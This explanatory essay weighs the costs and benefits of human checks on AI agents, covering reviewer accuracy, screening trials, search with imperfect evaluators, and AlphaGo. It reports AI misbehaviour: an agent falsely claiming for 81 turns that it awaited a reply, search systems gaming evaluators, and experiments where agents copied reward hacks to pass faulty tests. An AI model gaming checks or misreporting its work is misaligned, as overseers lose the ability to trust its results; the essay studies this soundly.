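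No clinician reviewed any cases in this study, though. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would get 90% of the escalated cases right, regardless of their number or difficulty. Records that confuse an agent may well confuse a clinician too. Under this assumption, no amount of review could raise accuracy above 90%, so a hospital that wanted 95% would have to improve its reviewers before improving its agent.

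### Errors in long jobs

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step job without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To finish 99% of such jobs without an error, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right.

The value of human checks depends on where the company places them. Suppose a reviewer checks every step of a 100-step job and fixes 60% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.4%, and the share of jobs that succeed rises from 37% to 67%. At $500 per failed job, the extra successes are worth about $152 per job, but 100 checks at $4 each cost $400. A single check at the end that rescues 60% of the failed jobs would raise the share to 75%. That is worth $190 per job, so the check would be worth doing even if it took twenty times as long as checking one step and cost $80. However, a final check comes too late to prevent some errors,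 such as a payment to the wrong account at step 12.

A run may fail long after the error that caused it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the original error. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In the paper's running example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A single human check after ten minutes could have ended this. The study includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often such a check would have interrupted work that was going well.

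The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent, and they probably aren't. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that taking account of an agent's earlier errors improved forecasts of its later ones in both datasets they tested, although they call the analysis exploratory and the error labels in one dataset provisional. When errors cluster, the same number of errors affects fewer jobs. If errors always came in pairs, an agent that averaged one error per 100 steps would finish 61% of its 100-step jobs without an error, instead of 37%. Clustering also makes the first visible error a good time to start checking. Yan and colleagues trained a controller on simulated projects to decide when a human should take over, and it did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. But they built the simulation so that checking reduces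 later errors, and a company would need to know whether that happens in practice.

#### The cost equation in *The Stochastic Gap*

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, put the two sides of the decision into one equation for a job with many steps. Let T be the average number of steps per case, H the average number that the agent hands to a person, and M the average number of errors in the steps it takes alone. An automatic step costs c_A, a human step costs c_H, and each error costs λ. The expected cost per case is

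C = c_A × T + (c_H − c_A) × H + λ × M

Handing over fewer steps lowers H but raises M. The agent hands over a step when the company's records contain too few similar situations, the sums involved are too large, or past employees did too many different things next. The equation measures this variety of next steps in bits. Two equally common next steps give one bit, and four give two.

The test used a multinational company's purchasing records, covering 251,734 cases and 1.6 million events. A simulated agent learned from the earlier 80% of the cases. In the later 20%, it either handed a step over to a person or did what employees had most often done in that situation. The table shows the results as the limit on unpredictability rises and the agent acts alone more often. A case counts as completed safely if every step the agent took alone matched what the employees had done.

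| Limit | Human steps per case | Completed safely | Completed safely with no human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits saves 0.76 human steps per case but spoils six more cases in every hundred. If a human step costs $4 more than an automatic one, the saving is about $3.04 per case, so the change saves money overall only if a spoiled case costs less than about $51. A spoiled payment to a supplier would often cost more than that.

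On the full set of records, with a limit of 2 bits, the agent could take 72.2% of steps alone, but only 49.6% of cases could run from start to finish without a person. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. So a company can automate more than half of the steps and still have nearly every case wait for a person.

The success rates don't show how well a real agent would perform, because the tested agent only copies the most common past action, and the test counts any departure from what the employees did as an error, even a sensible one. The test also treats every human step as correct. In terms of the simpler rule, Pal and Bhattacharya set the reviewer's detection rate at 100%.

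### How many errors reviewers catch

People who monitor a machine tend to get worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this idea to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation. As an automated system does more, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is less prepared when something goes wrong. Mitchell et al. argue that AI agents make this worse, because the user has to approve a stream of long, fast and technical steps while also trying to get a job done. Users stop reading what they approve, and over time they may lose the skill to judge it.

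The share of errors that reviewers catch may depend on how often the agent makes them. As an agent improves, its reviewers see fewer errors and may pay less attention. For example, a check might be worth $6 when the agent's error rate is 2% and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Halving the error rate to 1% cuts the value of the check to $3. If the share of errors caught also falls to 30%, the value drops to $1.50. The company then has good reason to drop the check, even though the way it organised the work made the check less effective.

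Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own reports. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a fair point about effort, but it doesn't show that reviewers fail to improve with practice.

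*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies that measured reviewers directly. Each study had 12 participants, who used or reviewed an agent that browses the web. In the first two studies, all of them were employees of a large technology firm. One task in the first study was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

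In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary of what it had done. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. If those rates held for the $4 check and the $500 error, checking would be worth its cost only above an error rate of 2.1% with the flowchart and 1.2% with the list. Each summary was used with different tasks, though, which may explain some of the gap. Two thirds of the answers in the study were wrong, and reviewers who see one error in fifty cases might catch a smaller share.

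For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Faster checking lowers c, so the new display could still save a company money. The extra confidence is a problem if someone later relies on the reviewer's judgment.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from one large company, and found that they aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They do some of it before the agent starts, by restricting what it can do and planning the work with it. When there is too much code to read, some treat passing tests as proof that the code is right. This takes less effort than reading the code, but agents sometimes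 write code that passes the tests and still doesn't work.

Companies can measure d. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. That is precise enough to tell the attentive reviewer in the example from the tired one. Other suggestions are to rotate people between tasks, have them record their own view before they see the agent's, and occasionally have them do the job without AI. All of these measures cost money, so they belong in c. Planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to look for the planted kind.

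### When people and AI decide together

A reviewer who knows less than the agent can make its work worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It still beat people working without AI, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that teams do worse than either alone. Combinations did worse mainly when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something, such as text. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI, and tended to hurt when the AI was better.

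The rule's term for spoiled cases predicts this. When the agent is right 98% of the time, a reviewer has 49 chances to spoil a correct answer for every chance to catch a wrong one. But in most such experiments a person made every decision after seeing the AI's advice, whereas a manager who can only stop a payment has fewer ways to do damage.

Later work in medicine suggests the same. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In other studies, wrong advice from an AI misled doctors, including some who had training in how AI works. But when an AI pointed out possible growths during colonoscopies, the share of patients in whom doctors found one rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. AI seems to help more when it points out something the doctor can then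 look at than when it offers a judgement the doctor can't easily verify. Sánchez chose the studies alone and without a systematic procedure, and the evidence on open-ended diagnosis comes only from the GPT-4 trial.

The review also reports some evidence that skills fade. In one study of colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine in their clinics and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

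### A randomised test of less human reading

The best evidence on removing human checks comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one with AI. In the AI group, software sorted the examinations by risk, sent each to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. Sánchez reports that this cut the reading workload by 44.2%, or almost one reading per woman. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group.

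Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show whether the missing readings did harm, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers found between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening, after screening missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result is compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or about 0.3 extra per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the new procedure narrowly passed.

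Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a correct result. So the hospitals made savings without losing accuracy, contrary to the simple rule. They removed the second reading where it was least likely to find anything and gave the remaining readers better information.

The trial removed the second reader and gave the first one help at the same time, so it can't show what either change would have done alone. A clinic that only dropped the second reader might do worse. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, and going from one to none is a bigger step than going from two to one. An earlier trial that Sánchez describes took that step for diabetic eye disease. In 900 people, an AI system with no specialist reviewing its results caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the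 people without the disease. That met the US regulator's targets, but the trial didn't compare the system with one that kept a specialist.

MASAI also shows that it can take years to find out what a check was worth. The last women joined in December 2022, and the figures on missed cancers appeared in January 2026. Most companies will decide whether to keep a check long before they have such figures.

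### Authority as a reason to stay informed

A company may want a person to decide even when the AI predicts better, and not only to catch errors. In the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an employee can make an effort to learn how good the options are, but has no reason to do so if the AI will decide anyway. The employer therefore has to choose between the AI's decisions, which fit the employer's interests better, and the information the employee would gather if the decision were theirs.

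Suppose an AI picks the better of two suppliers 80% of the time, and a purchasing clerk working alone does so 75% of the time. A clerk who sees the AI's choice and also phones the suppliers' other customers gets it right 85% of the time. If the AI makes the decision, the clerk stops making those calls and accuracy falls to 80%. If a wrong choice costs $500, having the clerk decide saves an average of $25 per decision, which might cover the cost of the calls.

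The model also implies that an employer who wants this effort may spend less on making the AI reliable, because a very reliable AI gives the clerk an excuse to accept whatever it recommends. Bainbridge had the same worry, but here the clerk stops checking because it is no longer worth the effort, not because of boredom or lack of practice.

The value of a human check depends on what the person can find out. The clerk's calls provide information that the AI doesn't have. The doctors in the GPT-4 trial had the final say, but they worked from the same written cases as the model and did not improve on its score. An accounts manager who approves payments by looking at the same invoice as the agent is in the same position as those doctors.

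### Cheap work and scarce checking

In the working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that, across the economy, the cost of doing work will fall much faster than the cost of checking it. Computing power and accumulated knowledge will keep lowering the first, while the second depends on human time and experience. They predict that agents will produce far more than people can afford to check, and that companies will find it profitable to use the unchecked output even though some of it meets the stated measure without doing what anyone wanted.

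They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so a company that automates those tasks trains fewer future experts. Meanwhile, its current experts write down what they know, and the company uses those records to train the systems that replace them.

Cheaper models don't by themselves make a check less worthwhile, because e × d × L > c doesn't include the price of running a model. But they do change which jobs are worth doing. Suppose an agent can write a sales report for 20 cents and the report is worth $3 to the company. If the report needed a $4 check, it wouldn't be worth ordering. Without the check, the company gains as long as errors cost it less than $2.80 per report on average. As agents get cheaper, companies will take on more work of this kind, so the share of work that nobody checks can grow even if companies keep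 all their existing checks.

The argument is weakest in claiming that verification has to stay expensive. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread were those whose output people can check in seconds, such as images and short pieces of code. Software can check some longer work too. A program can compare 100,000 payments with the bank statement, and the last check costs no more and is no less thorough than the first. Their argument applies best to work whose quality shows only later or can't be measured, such as advice on whether to buy another company.

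Organisations can ease the shortage by having one AI system check another, but this can create false confidence because the two may have the same blind spots. Suppose each of two AI checkers catches 60% of an agent's errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of the errors get past both, and the company in the running example loses $1.60 a case. If shared blind spots make both miss the same 40%, the second checker adds nothing and the company loses $4 a case. Each checker would score 60% when tested alone either way, so the company has to test them on the same set of errors and count how many get past both.

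## Valuing a larger search for solutions

When a company wants the best of many possible solutions, a human check limits how many it can try, as well as adding wages and delay. Suppose a delivery company has to choose the order in which a van visits 20 addresses. If the manager tells the software always to send the van to the nearest unvisited address, only one route is possible. If the manager just asks for the shortest route, the software can choose among 20 × 19 × … × 1 routes, or about 2.4 billion billion. Chan and colleagues describe this larger search space.

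The software still has to find a good route among them. Measuring them all would take about 77,000 years at a million routes a second, and a million routes picked at random may all be worse than the manager's. The software also needs an evaluator, such as a test, a simulator, a score or a person, to decide which candidate is best.

Human guidance can also improve a search. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, gave the AI search system AlphaEvolve a problem about point sets in which smaller sets are better. At first it found only mediocre ones. They then told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, and it eventually found sets of about that size. Advice from subject experts almost always improved its results significantly. So a company that stops specifying the method for its agents may still gain from paying an expert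 to describe the goal.

### An automated search loop

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, built a simple search loop in about 400 lines of code. The task is to fit a given number of circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Each round has four steps:

1. **Propose:** A language model receives the best program so far, its scores and the last 12 ideas tried. It writes a complete new program.
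2. **Score:** A computer runs the program for up to two minutes on each of 12 versions of the problem. A separate checker confirms that no circles overlap and adds up the radii.
3. **Keep the best:** If the total beats the previous best, the new program replaces the old one.
4. **Vary and repeat:** The result joins the history, and the model tries to improve on whichever program is now the best.

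Larger systems keep a population of programs and vary several at once. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, each program is a search method that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best solution it can. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent also runs its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring.

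People still choose the problem and write the evaluator, which took Georgiev and colleagues up to a few hours per problem on average. After that, nobody has to do anything between rounds.

A human evaluator would make the search much slower. Someone who takes ten minutes to judge a candidate can judge 48 in an eight-hour day. One computer that takes 100 seconds per candidate can judge 864 in 24 hours, and 20 computers can judge 17,280. At $60 an hour, 10,000 human judgements would cost $100,000 and take about a year of full-time work.

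### How much better is the best of N?

Suppose the quality of candidates follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the search draws N of them independently. Measure quality in standard deviations above the average. The expected quality of the best candidate is

B(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of candidates at quality x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a candidate has quality below x. Any of the N candidates could be the best, and the other N − 1 must then all be worse.

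| Candidates | Expected best | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

The figures for 10 and 100 are half the average gap between best and worst given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). For larger searches, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that avoids the integral: B(N) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴. It is within 0.01 of every figure in the table for 10 or more candidates.

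Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less than the last because candidates become much rarer as quality rises. About one candidate in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average, one in 740 is more than three above, and one in 32,000 is more than four above.

The normal distribution is least reliable at the extremes, which is where the best candidates are. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* uses the example of human height, which follows a normal distribution only up to two or three standard deviations from the mean, so the tallest people are taller than the curve predicts. If a few candidates are likewise far better than predicted, a large search is worth more than the table's estimates. It may be worth much less if a physical limit caps quality, as when the distances between addresses limit how short a delivery route can be.

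### When to stop

Let σ be the value of one standard deviation of quality, and c the cost of producing and judging one candidate. A search with a perfect evaluator then has an expected net value of

σ × B(N) − c × N

The company should stop when another candidate would add less than c to the first term. Suppose the delivery company is comparing plans for its whole fleet, and one standard deviation is worth $10,000 a year.

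| | Person judges | Software judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per candidate | $10 | $0.10 |
| Best number to try | about 320 | about 24,000 |
| Expected gain in the first year | $28,900 | $40,600 |
| Cost of the search | $3,200 | $2,400 |
| Net gain | $25,700 | $38,200 |

Cutting the cost of a candidate by 99% raises the net gain by about half, which is worthwhile but far smaller than the 75-fold increase in candidates. If a standard deviation were worth only $100, the company could gain at most a few hundred dollars from either search, and the time spent setting up the evaluator could easily cost more.

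A more expensive model may produce better candidates, so c isn't the only thing to consider when choosing a model. On an easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times more per token. The cheap model was therefore better value, and many runs with it cost only a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

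Each round of a search loop builds on earlier ones, so the candidates aren't independent. This can make early progress faster than the formula predicts, but progress may then stop. In Sander's run, the first $4.96 spent on the language model raised the total from 59.39 to 59.96, and the next $22.76 raised it by only 0.02. Sander reports ten new records, but the simple program that the search started from had already beaten all ten old ones before the model proposed anything.

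Sander suggests stopping when four rounds in a row add less than 0.01 in total. On this run, that would have saved half the money and lost 0.006 of the total. Sander tested the rule only on the run that had shown where progress stopped, so it may do worse elsewhere. The rule also ignores what an improvement is worth. The last $22.76 bought an improvement of about 0.03%, and a company that cut a $10 million annual fuel bill by 0.03% would save about $3,000 a year.

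*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four different search systems. Most runs improved in a few large jumps and then stopped improving. Typically, only four to six successive changes connected the starting program to the best one, and most of the other rounds contributed nothing. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

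Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used ordinary optimisation software to adjust the numbers in them. With only 24 trials per program, this matched or beat the final result of the full search in 13 of 15 cases. The sample is small and covers one kind of problem, but it suggests that a company should try cheap conventional tuning before paying for more rounds of search.

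### Choosing with an imperfect evaluator

So far the evaluator has always picked the best candidate. In practice it sees a score S that only partly reflects the true quality Q. If both follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, and have a correlation of ρ, then

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × R

where R is an error that has nothing to do with the score and averages zero. The candidate with the highest score has an expected score of B(N), so its expected true quality is ρ × B(N). Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, prove this and call it the verifier-quality law. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.3 captures 30% of the possible gain, however many candidates it sees.

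| How the company chooses | Candidates | Expected true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| Person, correlation 0.9 | 10 | 1.39 |
| Software, correlation 0.3 | 10,000 | 1.16 |
| Software, correlation 0.7 | 10,000 | 2.70 |
| Software (0.3) shortlists ten, then the person (0.9) chooses | 10,000 | about 2.3 |

The person does better with ten candidates than the weak software does with 10,000. The software would need about 300,000 candidates to match the person. If it had only 10,000, it would need a correlation of at least 0.36 to do so, and at 0.7 it would do almost twice as well as the person.

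The last row shows that a company can get most of the benefit of a large search and still have a person make the final choice. The ten candidates with the highest scores are about one standard deviation better than average, and the person's choice among them adds another 1.3. This takes ten human judgements, which cost $100 at the earlier price. The estimated gain assumes that the person and the software don't miss the same flaws.

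In Jiang and colleagues' main experiment, AI models generated videos of what would happen next in a physical scene. Single videos from the three models averaged between 25 and 41 points on a test of physical realism. Generating 16 videos instead of 4 raised the quality of the best one by 9.2 points, but none of the three automatic scores they tested could reliably identify the best video. The correlation between score and quality explained about 63% of the variation in how much of the available gain was achieved by choosing videos by score, so the law was a useful guide even though real scores aren't exactly normally distributed.

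#### Right-or-wrong answers

Some answers are simply right or wrong, and then a flawed evaluator puts a ceiling on success. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula. Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, τ the chance that the test accepts a right one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and the test accepts it with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the company uses a random accepted candidate, its chance of ending up with a right answer is

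(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose 20% of candidate answers are right, and the test accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The company has a 19% chance of using a right answer if it generates one candidate and a 67% chance if it generates ten, but adding more can't raise the chance above about 70%. With 100 candidates, at least one is almost certainly right, yet the company still uses a wrong one about 30% of the time. Halving the rate of false acceptances would raise the limit to 83%.

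Iyengar reports a large gap of this kind for a small language model on a set of maths problems. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one right answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. Adding evaluators doesn't always help. On a related set of problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

A company can measure its evaluator before it pays for a large search. Iyengar's method uses a small pilot with known right answers to decide how to divide a budget between generating candidates and checking them. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division in every setting, whereas each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. When quality varies by degree, people could judge a random sample of candidates and compare their judgements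 with the software's scores. But if a sample of 100 showed a correlation of 0.3, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.47, which is too wide a range to show whether the software beats a person who chooses from ten candidates.

#### Which tasks reward removing people

The case for removing people from the search is strongest when software can measure quality accurately with little effort, and when some solutions are much better than others. Planning delivery routes fits well because software can get a good estimate of a route's distance from a map, without anyone driving it. Making a program run faster also fits, if good tests confirm that it still gives the right results.

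A larger search adds almost nothing to paying invoices, because each invoice has one right amount. A company can still save wages by automating the work. A larger search may also help little with choosing a business strategy. Strategies differ enormously in value, but no quick score predicts which will succeed, so 10,000 of them may be worth less than ten that an experienced manager has read.

When a large search is worthwhile, a person can usually still make the final choice. Keeping that person costs the company little when it chooses one plan a year, but much more when it has to choose a new route every minute.

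### Specification gaming

The formula ρ × B(N) implies that a larger search never makes the result worse, but this holds only while the correlation ρ is the same for the highest scores as for ordinary ones. A larger search can also lead to specification gaming by finding candidates that score well because of a flaw in the evaluator. For example, a route planner that aims to minimise miles per completed delivery could mark the most distant addresses as undeliverable.

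Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits such a flaw and gets the highest possible score, although its quality is two standard deviations below average. For all other candidates, the score has a correlation of 0.7 with quality.

| Candidates | Expected quality without the flaw | Chance of picking an exploit | Expected quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 10% | 1.40 |
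| 1,000 | 2.27 | 63% | −0.43 |
| 10,000 | 2.70 | almost 100% | −2.00 |

A company that tested this evaluator on ten candidates would probably find nothing wrong, but with 10,000 it would almost certainly choose a worse-than-average solution. A loop could make this mistake sooner because it builds new candidates from the highest-scoring ones.

Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen and called it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check it at only a limited number of points. A search can then pass the check without solving the problem, by finding a function that is positive at those points and negative between them.

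A candidate can also fit the test too closely without exploiting an obvious flaw. Pelleriti and colleagues ran the programs that had scored best on public programming tests on private ones. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, producing programs that suited the public tests better than the task itself. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

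An organisation can check whether a search is exploiting its evaluator by keeping a second measure that the search never uses. The delivery company could compare the planned miles with the vans' odometers and count the parcels that didn't arrive. If the score keeps rising while these figures stay the same or get worse, the search is probably exploiting the evaluator. A sudden, very large improvement is another warning sign. Somebody should read the winning solution before the company uses it, which takes far less time than reading 10,000 candidates.

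The second measure can become less reliable if the company reruns the search every time the winner fails the hidden test, until one passes. The hidden test then becomes part of the evaluator, and a lucky or flawed candidate can get through. Sander's checker shares no code with the programs it checks, so a bug in one doesn't carry over to the other. This works well for circles in a square, where the rules fully define the goal, but an independent checker can't help if the rules leave out something that matters.

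### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can learn a cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, also called specification gaming, with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass particular tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer.

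When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's submitted code. Among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw it cheated. In another, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

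Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. But a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test, and no honest solution could pass it in these experiments. A reviewer who rejects bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore teach them the method. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

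After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether an earlier cheat had been accepted, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. Vaid recommends that a system run hidden tests before it marks any work as accepted. Starting a new agent for each job may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

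These rates don't show how often agents cheat in companies. Vaid deliberately used faulty tests, planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and studied only programming. About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company may therefore gain more from choosing a different model than from adding a reviewer, but it would have to test the model alongside other agents whose work it can see, because the model that cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat had looked fairly honest when it worked alone.

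## Checking the evidence from games

Chan and colleagues give only one example of a solution people might not have found, and it comes from a board game. A case like this supports giving a system more freedom only if it meets three conditions. First, the result must be measurably better than what people had. Second, skilled people must have looked for something better without finding it, because otherwise an expert might have matched the result with a month's work. Third, the gain must come from the system's freedom to choose its own method, not only from faster calculation. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any person, but it counts as ordinary automation because it follows a fixed procedure.

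### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, placing a black stone diagonally next to a white one, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players would normally play a shoulder hit closer to the edge so early in a game, because a stone on the fifth line lets the opponent take a lot of territory between it and the edge. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reports that some spectators thought the move must be a glitch. Google Arts & Culture quotes a professional who said that it "goes against all conventional teaching". Google DeepMind reports that Lee had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine, but called it creative after seeing this move.

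Google put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000. AlphaGo could estimate this because it had first learned from expert games. About 325 points on the board were empty, so someone choosing one at random would have been about 30 times more likely to play the move.

That figure measures how unusual the move was, and most unusual moves are bad. Moves this unlikely are also fairly common as a group. If 300 of the legal moves in a position each have a chance of one in 10,000, a person will play one of them about 3% of the time. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated chance, and it led to his only win of the match.

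Move 37 doesn't clearly meet any of the three conditions. AlphaGo won the game, but it also won three of the other four, so it might have won with an ordinary move. To measure the move's value, somebody would have to compare the chances of winning after it with the chances after the best alternative.

No one had tried and failed to solve this exact position either. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, found that 99% of professional openings had departed from every earlier game on record by move 21. But professionals had studied the general advice against such moves for centuries, and AlphaGo found an exception to it. AlphaGo was free to ignore that advice and also had far more computing power than a person, and a single move can't show how much each contributed.

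Chan and colleagues call move 37 "evidence of this possibility", which is about the strongest claim the move can support. But the reaction to it illustrates a drawback of requiring human approval. If a professional had needed to approve every move AlphaGo made, they might have rejected this one.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is a stronger test because its developers gave it the rules of Go but no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned by playing against itself.

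It starts with a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + kP√M / (1 + N)

Q is how well the move has done in the simulations so far, P is the network's probability for it, and N is how often the search has tried it. M is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and k is a constant. At first the search favours moves with a high P. As N grows, the second term shrinks and Q matters more. Each move's share of the tries becomes its probability in a new set, π, which is usually much better than p.

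When the game ends, z is 1 if the player won and −1 if the player lost. The developers' software then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

along with a small penalty that keeps the settings from growing too large. The first term is small when the network predicted the right winner, and the second when its move probabilities match those from the search. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

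This process could overlook a good move forever if the network gave it a very low probability. During training, DeepMind therefore replaced a quarter of P at the start of each search with random noise. With 325 legal moves, that raises a move's probability from one in 10,000 to an average of about one in 1,200. Most of the moves the program tries because of the noise are bad, but losing a practice game does no harm.

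Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The results below come from the two papers. Each match had 100 games.

| Match | Result | What the loser had taken from people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) v AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 | Expert games and hand-designed features |
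| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) v AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | Expert games and hand-designed features |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws | Grandmasters' rules for judging positions |
| AlphaZero v Elmo (shogi) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | Search rules designed for shogi |
| AlphaZero v AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60–40 | The rules of Go and the symmetry of the board |

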